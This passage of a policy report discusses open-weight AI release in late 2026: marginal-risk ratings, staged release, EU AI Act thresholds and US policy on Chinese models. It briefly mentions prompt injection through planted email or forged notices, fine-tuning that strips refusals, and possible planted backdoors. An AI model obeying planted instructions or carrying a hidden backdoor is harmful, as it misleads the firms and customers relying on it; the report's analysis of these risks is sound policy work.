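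Most of the harm from a hijacked assistant falls on the firm that chose the model and on its customers, and the firm can reduce that harm. The South Korean banks, by contrast, could not control which model their attacker used. Misuse by operators is therefore a stronger argument for restricting release than attacks on operators, which are mainly a reason to deploy models carefully.

### How developers use marginal risk

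Reflection AI used this reasoning to justify publishing Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* rates the model's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. The rating means Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues propose a broader comparison that also includes closed models and other tools.

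One biology test illustrates the difference between a model's absolute risk and the marginal risk of publishing it. Beam answered 48.5% of 200 questions on laboratory knowledge exactly right. The test's developer reports that a score of 33% is better than that of the median expert biologist, who answered questions matched to their own specialty. But Beam ranked eighth of 13 open-weight models, and the leader, Kimi K3, scored 59.3%. Despite its high score, publishing Beam therefore added little biological knowledge to what people could already download. The test covers routine laboratory knowledge and doesn't measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

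None of the four rated categories covers prompt injection, which Reflection tested separately. The shipping firm therefore can't use the "Limited" rating to judge how easily a stranger's email could hijack Beam.

Thinking Machines, another American developer, made a similar assessment before publishing its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned a version of each model to comply with harmful requests, to find out what a hostile user could get from it. These versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models already offered. This test is more realistic than measuring refusals, which a hostile user would remove. But the account describes no test of instructions planted in outside text, and Inkling had the highest hijacking rates in Reflection's comparison. A model that passes a careful misuse assessment can therefore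 still be a poor choice for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

Judging each release against the previous ones can hide a large total increase. Suppose developers consider any increase in dangerous ability of up to 5% immaterial, and each new model is 5% more capable than the best one already available:

ability after 15 releases = 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08 times the starting level

The ability has more than doubled, although no developer has published anything it considered a material change. Each model also becomes part of the comparison for the next. Thinking Machines judged Inkling against existing open-weight models, and Reflection later compared Beam with a group of models that included Inkling. Including Inkling probably didn't affect Beam's rating, because the group also included stronger models. But four Western companies published large models between mid-October and the start of December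 2026, and each could have cited the others in its comparison.

Holding back one model may achieve little if a rival publishes something equivalent next month, but if every developer reasons this way, nobody is responsible for the total risk. Developers could avoid this problem by comparing every model with what was available on a set date, or by agreeing on abilities that no published model should have, whatever others have released. Thinking Machines accepts part of this objection, calling a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient".

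### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that outsiders make models safer by examining them. Reflection AI's *frontier open intelligence* rejects "security through obscurity" in favour of research that anyone can join. Much of the evidence on prompt injection supports this. Researchers needed access to weights to train StruQ and SecAlign, to find that writing style can confuse a model about who is speaking, and to show that models designed to resist tampering don't resist it well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

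Open release also reduces dependence on a few suppliers. The shipping firm can keep using its model if the developer raises prices, closes or withdraws from the firm's country. According to Uren, Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", because a customer can't adapt them as freely. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked American lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models. It claims that companies across many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

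Earlier in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar request in a letter that Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also signed. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* points out that open-weight models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the answer, so their arguments need supporting evidence.

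The comparison with open-source software is the weakest part of the case for openness because, as Zingg and colleagues argue, researchers who find a flaw in a model often have no reliable way to fix it.

### The case for withholding the most capable models

The main argument for keeping some models closed is that a developer can publish a model later but can't recall it once it is out. The harm from wrongly publishing a model may continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy, while people lose only some months of use if a model is wrongly withheld. When nobody can estimate the risk well, this difference favours waiting.

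According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to parts of Huang's letter, arguing that a sufficiently capable model could help someone develop biological weapons from material that is already public. This also challenges the idea that filtering training data makes models safe, since a filtered model can still use facts it reads after training, and a more capable model might need less help from what it reads.

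Hacking is the most immediate example. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an unnamed American developer that competes with Z.ai claimed in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. In July, CAISI had found that Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of exploit-building, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Z.ai's models may have improved quickly, or the two evaluations may have measured different things.

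If the claim is right, it supports both sides. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders several months to find and repair flaws, but one company's restraint didn't keep the same ability from becoming freely available soon afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes an earlier case. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, but the example shows that developers apply different standards to models of similar ability.

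Limiting model capability would do little to protect the shipping firm. Reading port notices doesn't require a frontier model, and an older, weaker model can be easier to hijack.

### Staged and conditional release

Staged release is meant to keep some of the benefits of openness while developers learn about the risks. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which developers grant more access as they demonstrate more safety. Most models could remain fully open. For models above a defined risk threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as only vetted users can access records in medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Others could use and study the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without copying its weights.

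Thinking Machines suggests giving defenders early access, so that they can repair weak systems before attackers get the same model. Vetted groups could then fine-tune it on the developer's servers or examine its internals, and the public could use a monitored service before anyone publishes the weights. The company doesn't want publication to be automatic. Each step should depend on evidence from the previous one, and a model that is too risky to publish today may become safe once defences improve.

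A monitored period before the weights are published would help against prompt injection, even if the model poses little risk of misuse. People could attack complete assistants while the developer can still correct the model for all users, and the developer could then publish the corrected version. Saved copies would then have fewer flaws, though attackers could still find new ones.

Vetted downloads are fragile because one leak can end the restriction. If 500 organisations hold a copy and each independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

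1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A sandbox avoids this risk, but the shipping firm would lose the privacy and stability of running the model in-house.

The proposals also leave open the most difficult decision, which is when to move to the next stage. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify that move or how to measure whether society is ready. Without a shared rule, a developer under commercial pressure can decide that its own evidence is sufficient.

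Another approach is to offer developers legal protection in return for releasing models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that leading American developers are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. It proposes granting this protection only to companies that commit to publishing capable models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This would give operators a steadier supply of American models, but the proposal's safety would depend on who designs the evaluation and whether failing it would stop a scheduled release.

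### European law in December 2026

The EU AI Act reduces the paperwork for developers of open-source general-purpose models, except the most powerful ones. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties if the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

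Publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict large users or require separate commercial terms for certain uses. Kimi K3's licence requires some businesses to sign another agreement, so it probably wouldn't qualify.

The waiver doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, those that could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the developer can contest the presumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

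A common estimate of the computation used in the main stage of training is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold. The Act also counts later training, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes four weeks of it on 10,500 processors, so Beam could be above or below the threshold. A model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, would cross it after about 16 trillion tokens.

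These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand. Fine-tuning a model on dispatch records wouldn't make the shipping firm responsible for the whole model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm generally takes on that responsibility only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

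### American policy in December 2026

The US federal government encourages open-weight models and sets few conditions for publishing them. In July 2024, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks but not restricting publication for the time being. President Trump cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration has its own policy of supporting open weights.

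An order that Trump signed in June 2026 lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, describes the resulting framework as voluntary and limited to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Open-weight models are exempt at first but could face review if their abilities improve sharply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption. The details are uncertain because the administration hadn't published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

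The government may examine a closed model but not an equally capable open-weight one. The risk of misuse would suggest the reverse, because a developer could still withdraw the closed model, while nobody could recall the open-weight one. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since the administration wants American alternatives to Chinese models.

Policy is stricter towards Chinese models. A Department of Homeland Security order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. In November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed extending the ban to all Chinese-developed models in government systems and federal contract work. They also want Chinese models removed from sensitive functions in critical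 infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that the administration is considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that these were still proposals at the start of December and that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The chairmen will therefore lose control of their committees in January.

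The security argument for a broad ban is also incomplete. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary tests may miss harmful behaviour in Chinese models, but Uren replies that this could be true of any AI system. A ban would reduce exposure to any backdoor a Chinese developer had planted, but it wouldn't stop a forged port notice from misleading an American model or stop criminals from using copies they already have.

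Companies may also find it hard to comply, because a supplier can rename a Chinese model and build it into another product. If the shipping firm carries cargo for the US government, it should record which models it uses and find out which ones its software suppliers use.
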